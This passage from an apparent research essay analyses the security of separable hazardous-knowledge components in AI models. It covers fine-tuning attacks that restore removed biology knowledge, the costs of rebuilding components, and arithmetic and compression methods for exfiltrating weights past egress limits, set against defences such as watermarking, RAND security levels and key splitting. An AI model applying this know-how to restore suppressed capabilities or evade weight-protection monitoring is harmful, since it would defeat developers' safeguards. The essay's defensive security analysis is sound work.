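Roland and colleagues attacked their GRAM bases with 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and the bases resisted about as well as filtered models did. But the developer's training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject, so the attacker had little more than 1% of that amount. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary. They also used the same 512 passages at every model size, while the training data grew with the model, so the attacker's share was probably nearer 0.2% for the largest model. Larger models recovered less in these tests partly because the attacker had relatively less data.

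Another of their experiments gives more evidence about what it takes to rebuild a component, although they ran it for a different purpose. The LoRA adapters that they compared with GRAM were added to a filtered base model and trained on the full 40 million tokens for each subject. With the virology adapter, that model predicted virology text about as well as a model trained on virology from the start. An outsider with the same papers could rebuild a component in the same way. Together, the two experiments suggest that half a million tokens are too few to restore a subject of this size and that 40 million are enough, at least for predicting text with an 800-million-parameter model.

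O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found much stronger resistance to fine-tuning. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after using a keyword list to remove documents that might bear on biological threats. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers that accompany WMDP, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

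The two sets of results may not conflict. The keyword filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, or around 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. An attacker who trained on 305 million tokens, counting two passes over the same papers, used well under 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because the filter was designed to remove too much, and most of what it removed was probably harmless. Still, in both cases the attacker failed with a small fraction of the withheld text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions. A stronger base model might learn more from the same papers.

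REX bases are far easier to restore. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned Qwen3.5 base directly, on the 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data they used elsewhere, and its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. When they instead put the experts back, fine-tuned the full model and then removed the experts again, the score was 42.8%. While the experts are in place, the router sends them text related to biology, so removing them also removes much of what the model relearned. The table gives the results for all three models, as percentages of WMDP questions answered correctly.

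| Model and subject | Cleaned base | Experts added back, no training | Cleaned base, fine-tuned directly | Full model fine-tuned, then experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 80.8 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 71.0 | 55.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 46.5 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 52.8 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
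| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

On Qwen3.5, ordinary fine-tuning produced 63% of the biology gain that came from adding the experts back. On Intern-S2, it produced a larger gain than the experts did. The fine-tuning was not meant to restore the knowledge, and the researchers had removed life-science material from the data. A determined attacker would train on biology texts and presumably do better. The cybersecurity base models regained less from fine-tuning, so the experts would still save a thief some work there.

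Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the unlearning step. It returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to the scores they had after the experts were removed but before unlearning, 62.9% and 64.3% respectively. Gemma 4 and the cybersecurity models recovered only partly. The result is a reason for caution about base models released before instruction training. Its implications for the finished public model, which scored 42.8%, are less clear because none of Jin and colleagues' training runs starts from that model.

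The better a developer separates hazardous knowledge from the base model, the more valuable the component becomes. If the base still contains the knowledge in a suppressed form, as the REX bases appear to, a thief can recover much of it without the component. If the base never learned the subject, the component may be the only quick way to add that knowledge. Making the public model safe against tampering therefore also gives a thief more reason to steal the component.

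### The cost of computing and the cost of text

Computing time is a small part of the rebuild cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Qwen3.5 has about 3 billion active weights. Training it on 250 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁸), or 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern AI accelerator peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training often achieves 30 to 40% of that, so the run would take three or four hours on one accelerator.

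The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* provide a check on this figure. The formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so each chip ran at about a tenth of its peak speed. At that rate, the Qwen3.5 run would take about 12 hours on one chip. One chip does not have enough memory to train every weight in a 35-billion-parameter model, so the work would be spread over several, but the total chip time would be similar. If a chip rents for a few dollars an hour, the run would cost tens of dollars. Training a much larger model, with 50 billion active weights, on a billion tokens of text would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

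Good training text costs an attacker far more than compute. In the 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues concede that resisting 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect high-quality data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. WMDP is also a fairly harmless stand-in for really dangerous text. Assembling the real thing would take people who can recognise it, and they are hard to find. The paper adds that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm a model could do after training on it.

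If data and expertise are the scarce ingredients, a component's value depends mainly on what the developer trained it on. The GRAM virology module came from a public archive of scientific papers, and REX used the WMDP papers. An outsider with some skill could gather similar material at less risk than breaking into a company. A component that contains a laboratory's unpublished results, or a security firm's records of unpatched flaws, would be a much better target, because the thief could not get that material elsewhere.

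The same would be true of a component shaped by expensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. For cybersecurity, this might involve thousands of purpose-built practice networks and a lot of computing. The finished weights would contain the benefit of all this training. REX could concentrate that benefit in the experts, since it is meant to steer updates from hazardous text into them while the developer trains the full model. Neither GRAM nor REX has been tried with this kind of training, so this is a prediction about future components.

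The effort needed to rebuild a component also depends on who is rebuilding it. If the component was built from public papers, a well-funded government team could probably rebuild it in weeks and would gain little by stealing it. Someone with no experience of training models might never manage to rebuild it, but could use a stolen copy if somebody else posted it online. The people who would gain most from such a component therefore mostly couldn't steal it themselves, so the worst outcome of a theft is probably that the thief, or someone who buys from the thief, publishes it.

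### The training text as a target

To build a component, a developer has to collect and label text on the hazardous subject. If that text is the scarce ingredient in rebuilding the capability, it is also worth stealing, and the files are small. The WMDP biology collection has 24,453 documents. Two passes over it came to 305 million tokens, so it contains about 150 million, or roughly 600 megabytes of plain text at four characters per token. That is less than a third of the estimated size of the Qwen3.5 experts that Jin and colleagues made with it. The 40 million tokens used for a GRAM module would take up about 160 megabytes before compression.

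Unlike the component, the training text can be used with any base model, including future ones, and a thief can also read it. When the documents are public papers, the value lies in the selection, because experts have already picked the relevant few from millions. WMDP's biology collection is available only to people who register for it.

A trained filter is valuable for a similar reason. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from 198,184 labelled documents to find worrying biology text in a large web crawl. A developer could use it to remove that text, but someone else could use it to keep only that text. They published their filtering code, which seems reasonable for a harmless proxy. A developer who had trained a filter on truly dangerous examples would have to be more careful.

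Developers who filter their training data also face this problem, because they need the same labels, but they can delete the removed text once the filtered model is trained. A developer who sells access to a virology component has a reason to keep that text, because it will want to make a new component for each new base model. It will probably store the text somewhere that the people who prepare training data can reach.

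### How far the test scores can be trusted

Most of these estimates rest on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that may exaggerate how much a component would help someone with bad intentions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that its biology questions test factual knowledge related to the risk, while a real attempt may also require working with images and using tools over many steps. A model that knew no biology could also score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

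In the REX results, the cleaned Qwen3.5 base scored 32.4%, below the 46% that the longest-answer trick achieves. The unlearning step may have disrupted the model's ability to handle biology questions as well as its knowledge of the answers. If so, part of the 48-point gain from adding the experts back is recovered test-taking skill. Measured from 46%, the gain would be about 35 points, which is still large, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

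The same doubt applies to the evidence on rebuilding. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filled documents about biological threats with errors, then trained their filtered models on them. These documents should not teach correct facts, yet scores on the biology test often went up. They suspect that the models had gained enough general familiarity with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no life science, so its effect on Qwen3.5 could be a mixture of uncovered knowledge and better test technique. The objection therefore lowers both the estimated value of the component and the estimated success of rebuilding it, and it isn't clear which falls more.

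Another result is more direct evidence against the component's value. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to draft 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. Someone with a capable public base model and the right papers can therefore get many of the facts without the component. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in such cases, because the person could have searched for the papers directly.

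One contributor to the discussion of the July 2026 post on GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replies that removing the knowledge is still worthwhile. Without it, a model may have to read millions of tokens of virology to work everything out from supplied documents, which is expensive, and the developer of a closed model can watch for people who supply them. Once the base model is public, the developer can't monitor its use, and the only remaining obstacles are the expense and the trouble of finding the documents. Avoiding these may be most of what a thief gains from a component built from published papers. A component containing unpublished practical knowledge, such as why an experiment keeps failing, would be worth more, because the thief could not supply a paper in its place.

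## Does a small file escape defences that rely on models being large?

A thief who breaks into a developer's servers still has to copy the weights out. For a leading model, this means moving hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes, which takes time and shows up in the network traffic, whereas a customer list or a piece of source code can be copied in seconds. Developers have begun to build defences that rely on the weights being this large. Packing most of a hazardous capability into a component with only a few per cent of the weights weakens those defences.

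### Why size has been a defence

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research in February 2024, describes egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a company's servers in a given time. A company that serves a model over the internet has to send out the model's answers, but not its weights. If the answers take up little space compared with the weights, the company can impose such a limit. Even an intruder with full control of the servers then can't copy the weights out faster than the limit allows.

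How well this works depends on the ratio of the model's size to the volume of its answers. Greenblatt estimated this ratio from how developers use their computing budgets. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of text per weight. If a company expected its best model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on, the company would probably do better to train a stronger model. He concluded that such a model's lifetime output is probably at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself.

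Greenblatt was less hopeful about egress limits protecting weaker models that answer many requests, because these models have smaller weights and more traffic. The problem is worse for a component on a busy server. Even for large models, he put only about a 25% chance on egress limits cheaply stopping every thief who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security, and about 60% on the limits being a useful defence without strong guarantees.

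### Who uses egress limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. Most of the measures it described were standard practice at security-conscious companies, but it described this one as more specific to protecting model weights. The controls can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying a model. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its network.

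Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and said they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the list that August, according to a blog post about the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the limits are.

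No other leading developer appears to have announced a cap on volume, though companies publish little about their security. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI blocks its computers from the wider internet by default and requires approval for external connections. Because that rule restricts connections rather than volume, it would apply to a small file as much as to a large one.

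The most ambitious proposal is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes protections for security level 5, the top of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Defences at this level should plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Weights would stay in isolated enclaves, where hardware would cap the outgoing data rate even if every other defence failed. Anything too big to send under the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

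Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that where they are not, "alternative controls are required." A model could easily meet this condition while a component cut from it fails it.

### A day for the model, hours for an adapter

The closest direct comparison is in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which estimates very roughly that a leading company sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up 1 TB. A cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve the company's customers would therefore delay a thief by about a day.

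The paper then considers an organisation that runs a public model on its own premises with a private LoRA adapter. If the adapter is 100 MB and the organisation sends out 1 GB a day, the cap delays a thief by 2.4 hours. The adapter in this example contains nothing hazardous, but a stolen component is worth most when it is a small secret add-on to a public base model. One module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model is also almost exactly 100 MB.

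These are worst cases, in which the thief uses the entire allowance and customers get nothing. A commenter on the post asks whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Presumably someone would, but two hours of failures leave much less time to find the cause and cut the connection.

Rinberg and colleagues describe egress limits as a way to gain time to detect an intrusion and respond to it. If the whole file can leave before anyone responds, detection comes too late to prevent the theft. The developer therefore has to compare the time it takes to copy the component with its own response time. It also has to enforce the cap over short periods, since a limit of 1 GB a day would not slow a single 100 MB transfer.

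### The arithmetic of a slow theft

A more patient thief would take a little each day and try to stay below the threshold for an alarm. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this case. They assume that the intruder is already inside and can read the unencrypted weights, and that the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft on each day. In simplified form, their model is:

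T = size of the weights × c ÷ volume that can leave unnoticed each day

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

T is the number of days the theft takes, and c is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression, so c is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. The second line follows because the thief must escape detection on each of the T days.

Brown and colleagues apply this to a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 TB) and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. By their highest estimates, about 0.6 GB a day could leave a text-only service unnoticed. At that rate, copying the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days (more than 16 years) and succeed about 0.25% of the time. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days and succeed 83% of the time.

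Brown and colleagues count a theft that the defender interrupts as a failure because they assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, since whichever one per cent of the weights the thief copied first would be useless. But in a separated model with a public base, the right few per cent of the weights are nearly all that the thief needs.

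As a hypothetical example, suppose a model takes up 2 TB and an attacker can extract 1 GB of it a day, with a 1% chance of being detected each day.

| What the thief copies | Size | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2 TB | 2,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| Whole model, compressed 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 | 28% |
| Component with 5% of the weights | 100 GB | 100 | 37% |
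| Component with 1% of the weights | 20 GB | 20 | 82% |

The last row is the most worrying, but its 1% component is smaller than any researchers have described. The GRAM modules and REX experts make up 3 to 7% of their models. At 5%, the component is only slightly easier to steal than a compressed copy of the whole model. Separation therefore makes this kind of theft much easier only if the component is considerably smaller than the compressed model, or if the model compresses less well than Brown and colleagues expect.

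When p is small, the chance of success is close to e^(−p × size ÷ daily volume). Making the file a hundred times smaller therefore helps the thief about as much as making detection a hundred times less likely, or letting a hundred times more data out each day. A defender could compensate by raising the detection chance or reducing the daily volume, but the change would have to be large. To hold the thief's chance of success to 1%, the defender in the example needs a daily detection chance of 0.23% for the uncompressed model, 3.6% for the compressed one and 21% for the 20 GB component.

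### How far compression goes

The 16-fold figure comes from experiments on a small model. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, but they usually stop at about fourfold because the compressed model has to work quickly and well as it stands. A thief can accept much more damage to the model and repair it afterwards with further training. Brown and Mazeika reported the result at a 2024 workshop in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, and the 2026 paper gives it in full.

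Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-weight model, about 14-fold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then trained it on a billion tokens of general text and instruction data, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score fell to 48.4%. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed weights must have preserved the knowledge.

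The larger model tested, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, which is only sevenfold compression, and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the two models' results are hard to compare. The results do not show that large models keep their abilities under heavy compression.

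Brown and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold. Both claims rest entirely on how closely the compressed weights match the originals on average. They lacked the resources to fully test what the compressed Llama models could do. Small average errors in the weights can still ruin a model's answers, so the 160-fold figure is better read as a hypothesis.

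Nobody appears to have tried heavy compression on a hazardous component. If the 20 GB component in the example also shrank 16-fold, it could be exfiltrated in little more than a day. It might not shrink so well, because repairing compression damage to a virology component might take virology text, which is much harder to assemble than the free and plentiful general text used to repair the Qwen2 models.

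### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 82% in the example is the chance that a thief who has already broken in and found the weights completes the last step of the theft. Most security work goes into preventing the earlier steps, and most of those defences don't depend on the size of the weights. Of the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 list, only egress limits clearly depend on the weights being large. The others include requiring a second employee's approval for access to weights, banning unapproved software on staff computers, and blocking staff from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. A developer can apply all of these to a 20 GB file as easily as to a 2 TB one. However, the attackers most likely to reach the last step are sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and the list comes with a warning that the programme is not designed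 to stop them.

Developers also have to protect secrets that are too small for any egress limit to stop. These include algorithmic insights, the ideas that make one developer's training methods better than another's. In its framework for guarding them, RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because they are distributed, but not impossible to protect. A component is easier to protect in this respect because nobody can memorise it and the developer can know where every copy is.

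The example also assumes that the thief can get the matching base model elsewhere. Otherwise the thief has to steal the whole model, and the first two rows of the table apply. A detachable component therefore weakens egress limits most when the developer publishes the base model.

Theft on removable media bypasses the network. Brown and colleagues leave anyone who could carry out a drive out of their analysis, and Greenblatt's proposal needs guards, searches and a building with a single entrance to deal with such people. Even a whole model's size gives little protection, because a portable drive can hold 2 TB. Separating the component therefore makes less difference to this kind of theft than to theft over the network.

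Finally, the example unrealistically assumes a constant daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge ignoring that more activity by the intruder might raise this chance. In practice, it probably rises with the volume of data transferred, so alarms triggered by volume are likely to be least effective against the smallest files. The example may therefore understate the advantage of a small component.

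### Restoring the advantage with less traffic

A developer cannot do much about the size of a component, but it can reduce the traffic from the machines that hold it. If only approved users need the full model, those machines send far fewer answers, and the cap on their outgoing traffic can be much lower. If the component has 1% of the weights and approved users account for 1% of the traffic, the ratio of weights to traffic is the same as it was for the whole model on the public service. This works only if the developer keeps the component off every machine that serves the public.

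Whether the cap can be low enough depends on the component's absolute size. Rinberg and colleagues estimated, from about 20 people working on AI safety, that such a team's use of models and agents produces around 5 GB of outgoing data a week, or 0.7 GB a day. Under a cap at that level, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy out a 100 MB component in under four hours. A component cut from a trillion-weight model might take up 60 to 140 GB, and copying it would take 86 to 200 days. Most components researchers have built so far are too small for egress limits to protect, but the limits might protect one cut from a leading model if few people use the component.

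Compressing answers before sending them would allow a lower cap. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size without loss, and to 9% with adapters trained for different topics. They estimate that this extends the worst case from one day to ten for the 1 TB model, and from 2.4 hours to one day for the 100 MB adapter. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible roughly doubles both times again, although they tested this only on mathematics and coding problems.

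In their most extreme method, a small model outside the secure area drafts an answer and improves it using the large model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the area. If this worked every time, it could delay the theft of the adapter for 25 days. It currently solves between 7% and 72% of the problems the small model initially gets wrong, depending on the test, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is not ready for use.

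All of these methods multiply the time needed to steal a model or an adapter by the same factor, so the adapter remains easier to steal. For the adapter, though, the first few days of delay matter most. Extending a theft from two hours to one day could give a security team time to respond, while extending it from 100 days to 1,000 may add little if the team would have found the intruder anyway.

Defenders can check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate whether the model produced each token sent to a user, which limits how much other data could leave in ordinary traffic. This directly reduces the daily volume in the formula, and it is as useful for a small file as for a large one.

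### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty that made its weights less alike and so harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10% less effective, which would add less than two weeks to the 125 days in the example. The penalty would not protect a component small enough to steal uncompressed.

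The second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a capable attacker could undo much of the rearrangement, though reassembling a whole model remained difficult. The defence also relies on the theft lasting through many rearrangements. If an attacker copies a separate component between two of them, all its parts will fit together.

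They consider the third defence, forensic watermarking, the most promising. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a hidden 128-bit signature, which records when and where that copy of the weights was in use. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the signature to identify the server or data centre it came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits had changed, and the signature's built-in error-correcting code recovered it perfectly.

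Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. Their test also used very light fine-tuning compared with the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, so it is uncertain whether the mark would survive the kind of theft they warn about. A component might keep its mark better, because a thief who took REX experts uncompressed would not need to train them further. One weight matrix was enough to hold the signature, and a component has many, although the matrices in a small GRAM module may be too small to hold it as reliably. A developer who put a different signature in each copy could also tell which approved user's copy had leaked.

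A watermark doesn't slow the theft or stop anyone from using the component. It can help the developer fix the security gap and pursue whoever was responsible, but only after somebody finds a copy. That may never happen if the thief keeps the component private. If the thief posts it online, other people will have copies by the time the developer reads the watermark.

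## How should protection be divided between the base and the component?

Protections other than egress limits cost money and slow down research, so a developer can't apply the strongest ones everywhere. With a separated model, the developer could guard the component heavily and the base lightly. Whether that makes sense depends on who might steal each file and what they could do with it.

### RAND's five levels

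*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for weight security. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop, and each level adds measures to those of the level below. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and worked from a list of 38 ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added for the weights |
|---|---|---|
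| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Access control, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A few centrally managed copies, dedicated machines, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
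| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every network, or tamper-proof devices that never output the weights |

Central storage matters because a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. At SL2, staff may copy the weights to other servers if each copy follows the same rules. At SL3, the developer keeps a few copies in managed locations, and RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make another copy.

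Under SL3, staff also have to use the weights through software that answers requests without exposing the weights themselves, for instance by accepting and returning text. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals don't qualify, because they give full access to the weights. This complicates work for the developer of a separated model, whose researchers need to examine its internals to check where the hazardous knowledge ended up.

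Confidential computing, which RAND adds at SL4, protects weights while a model is running. The processor isolates an area (a trusted execution environment, or enclave) that even the machine's administrator can't read. It can also prove to a remote computer which program is running inside (attestation). For weights, RAND requires that the enclave resist physical attack, that the encryption key never leave it, and that it run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. In 2024, the versions available for AI accelerators did not meet the requirement on physical attack.

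RAND based some of its limits on outgoing data on the assumption that a thief needs most of the model. One option for SL3 caps outgoing data at about 1% of the weights' total size per year, and the suggested cap for SL4 is 5%. RAND advised a wide safety margin, partly because a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous alone, but it doubted that 1% of the weights would be of much use. That was reasonable for ordinary models in 2024. The components that researchers have since built make up 3 to 7% of their models, so a developer could stay within the 5% limit and still lose a whole component in 7 to 17 months. At SL5, RAND would let up to 50 GB a month leave an isolated network, which is 25 times the size of the Qwen3.5 experts. A developer would need to base these limits on the size of the component.

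### What developers have committed to

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and no developer appears to claim to have reached it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The task force's March 2026 draft (version 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues) concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a US national effort to reach SL5.

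The draft would let a developer protect the base and the component differently. Its strictest rules apply to "covered models", which each organisation designates by their capabilities. Lower-risk models can run outside the enclaves that hold the covered weights, and a base without its component might qualify as lower-risk. However, the draft is mainly meant for companies using powerful models in their own research, so it forbids any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could not send requests over the internet to a component kept there, and a developer would therefore struggle to sell access to a component with SL5 protection.

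Developers' own policies call for less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December, ties security to what a model can do. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. If it could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, the policy calls for security roughly in line with SL4. But SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January.

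OpenAI has two overlapping documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The first distinguishes High from Critical capabilities. According to a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model with a Critical rating, for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had already reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

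Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

All three companies apply protection to a model and its capabilities, and none appears to have a separate rule for a component that the developer can remove.

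### Should the level follow the component?

These policies imply that the base can have weaker protection than the component. Suppose that a model needs SL4 only because it could help someone design a new pathogen, and that the developer has moved this ability into 5% of the weights. The other 95% would no longer need SL4. This could make a large difference, because SL4 and SL5 include measures that RAND's experts expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. A company might accept those measures on a few servers for approved users, but not across its whole public service. If the developer publishes the base, it doesn't need to protect its own copies, because RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

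This reasoning holds only if the base lacks the capability and some retraining would not restore it. Cheap, ordinary fine-tuning restored much of the biology score of Qwen3.5's cleaned base, so keeping that base at SL2 would in effect keep much of the hazardous capability at SL2. Anthropic's policy allows for this possibility, since its recommendations cover harm from modified weights as well as stolen ones. A lower level is easier to justify for a GRAM base, or one trained on filtered data, but only against attackers without a large supply of the missing text.

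The base may also be dangerous in other ways. A leading model without virology can still write software, plan long projects and do AI research. Google DeepMind's levels make this point sharply, because they ask for more security around automated AI research than around help with biological weapons. Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can automate its research staff's work, whether or not that model knows any virology. Removing a component lowers the level that the base needs only if nothing left in the base calls for the same level:

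level for the base = highest level that any of its capabilities calls for, including those that cheap retraining could restore

A model might need SL4 protection for its virology knowledge and its AI research ability, SL3 for its hacking skills, and SL2 for everything else. Removing the virology would still leave the base at SL4 because of the AI research ability. To reach SL3, the developer would have to remove that ability too, but it depends on general skill at programming and reasoning, which is probably among the hardest things to separate. For the most capable models, a component might therefore not save much on protecting the base. It could save more on a smaller model with one worrying speciality.

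The component does not always need the highest security level. RAND's levels correspond to types of attacker, and the state teams that SL5 is meant to stop would gain little from a component they could rebuild from public papers. Criminals and disgruntled employees are more worrying for such a component, and SL3 aims to stop both, so SL3 or SL4 seems reasonable. SL5 makes more sense for a component that contains unpublished results or expensive training that no outsider could reproduce, and that component may need more protection than its base.

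### What a small, rarely used file makes possible

RAND's SL5 would keep weights on an isolated network except when they are in production use. For a component, a developer could go further and keep the only copies on encrypted drives in a safe. This is practical mainly because the component is used rarely, and only when an approved user asks for it, whereas the public service runs on the base continuously.

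A small component loads quickly enough that a server could run the base all day, load the component only for approved sessions and wipe it from memory afterwards. At 5 GB a second, a plausible speed for a fast drive, a 2 GB component loads in under half a second, while a 2 TB model takes almost seven minutes. If approved users need the component for two hours a day, it is in memory about 8% of the time. This helps against an intruder who gets in briefly, but one who can stay for a week can wait until the component is loaded.

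The encryption key needs its own protection, which a hardware security module can provide. This tamper-resistant device uses a secret key without revealing it to the computer it is attached to. The developer can store the encrypted component on an ordinary server and set the module to unlock it only for a machine that has passed attestation. For SL5, RAND would prefer a similar device that holds the weights themselves, runs the model and can never output the weights, though it knew of no existing device of this kind. A component would be easier to fit into one than a whole model, but the device would still have to do the component's share of the computation for every token.

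A small component also makes decoys easier to set up. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to look, so that opening it sets off an alarm. A fake component would take up a few gigabytes and look as convincing as the real one. But many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective.

Backups are a harder choice, because each one is another copy to guard. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a later set of security controls, tells developers to back up model weights regularly. At SL5, however, RAND wants no way to recover a lost key, even if this means losing the data for good. Few companies would take that risk with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a developer can remake a component from the base and the training text in days or weeks, so it could keep one spare copy or none, as long as it protects the text as well as the component.

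### Splitting the key among custodians

If a single key protects the component, a thief has to steal only that key to unlock it, and losing the key means losing the component. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among n custodians so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

For a 3-of-5 scheme, the developer hides the key in a quadratic curve, because three points are enough to fix a quadratic and two are not. Suppose that the key is the number 12. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 7, and does all the arithmetic in remainders after division by 31:

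f(x) = 12 + 5x + 7x² (remainder after division by 31)

Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. The five shares are 24, 19, 28, 20 and 26. The developer then destroys the formula. The key is the value of the curve at x = 0, which any three custodians can work out by a standard method called interpolation. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

3 × 24 − 3 × 19 + 1 × 28 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 12.

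Custodians 3, 4 and 5 would use different multipliers and get the same answer:

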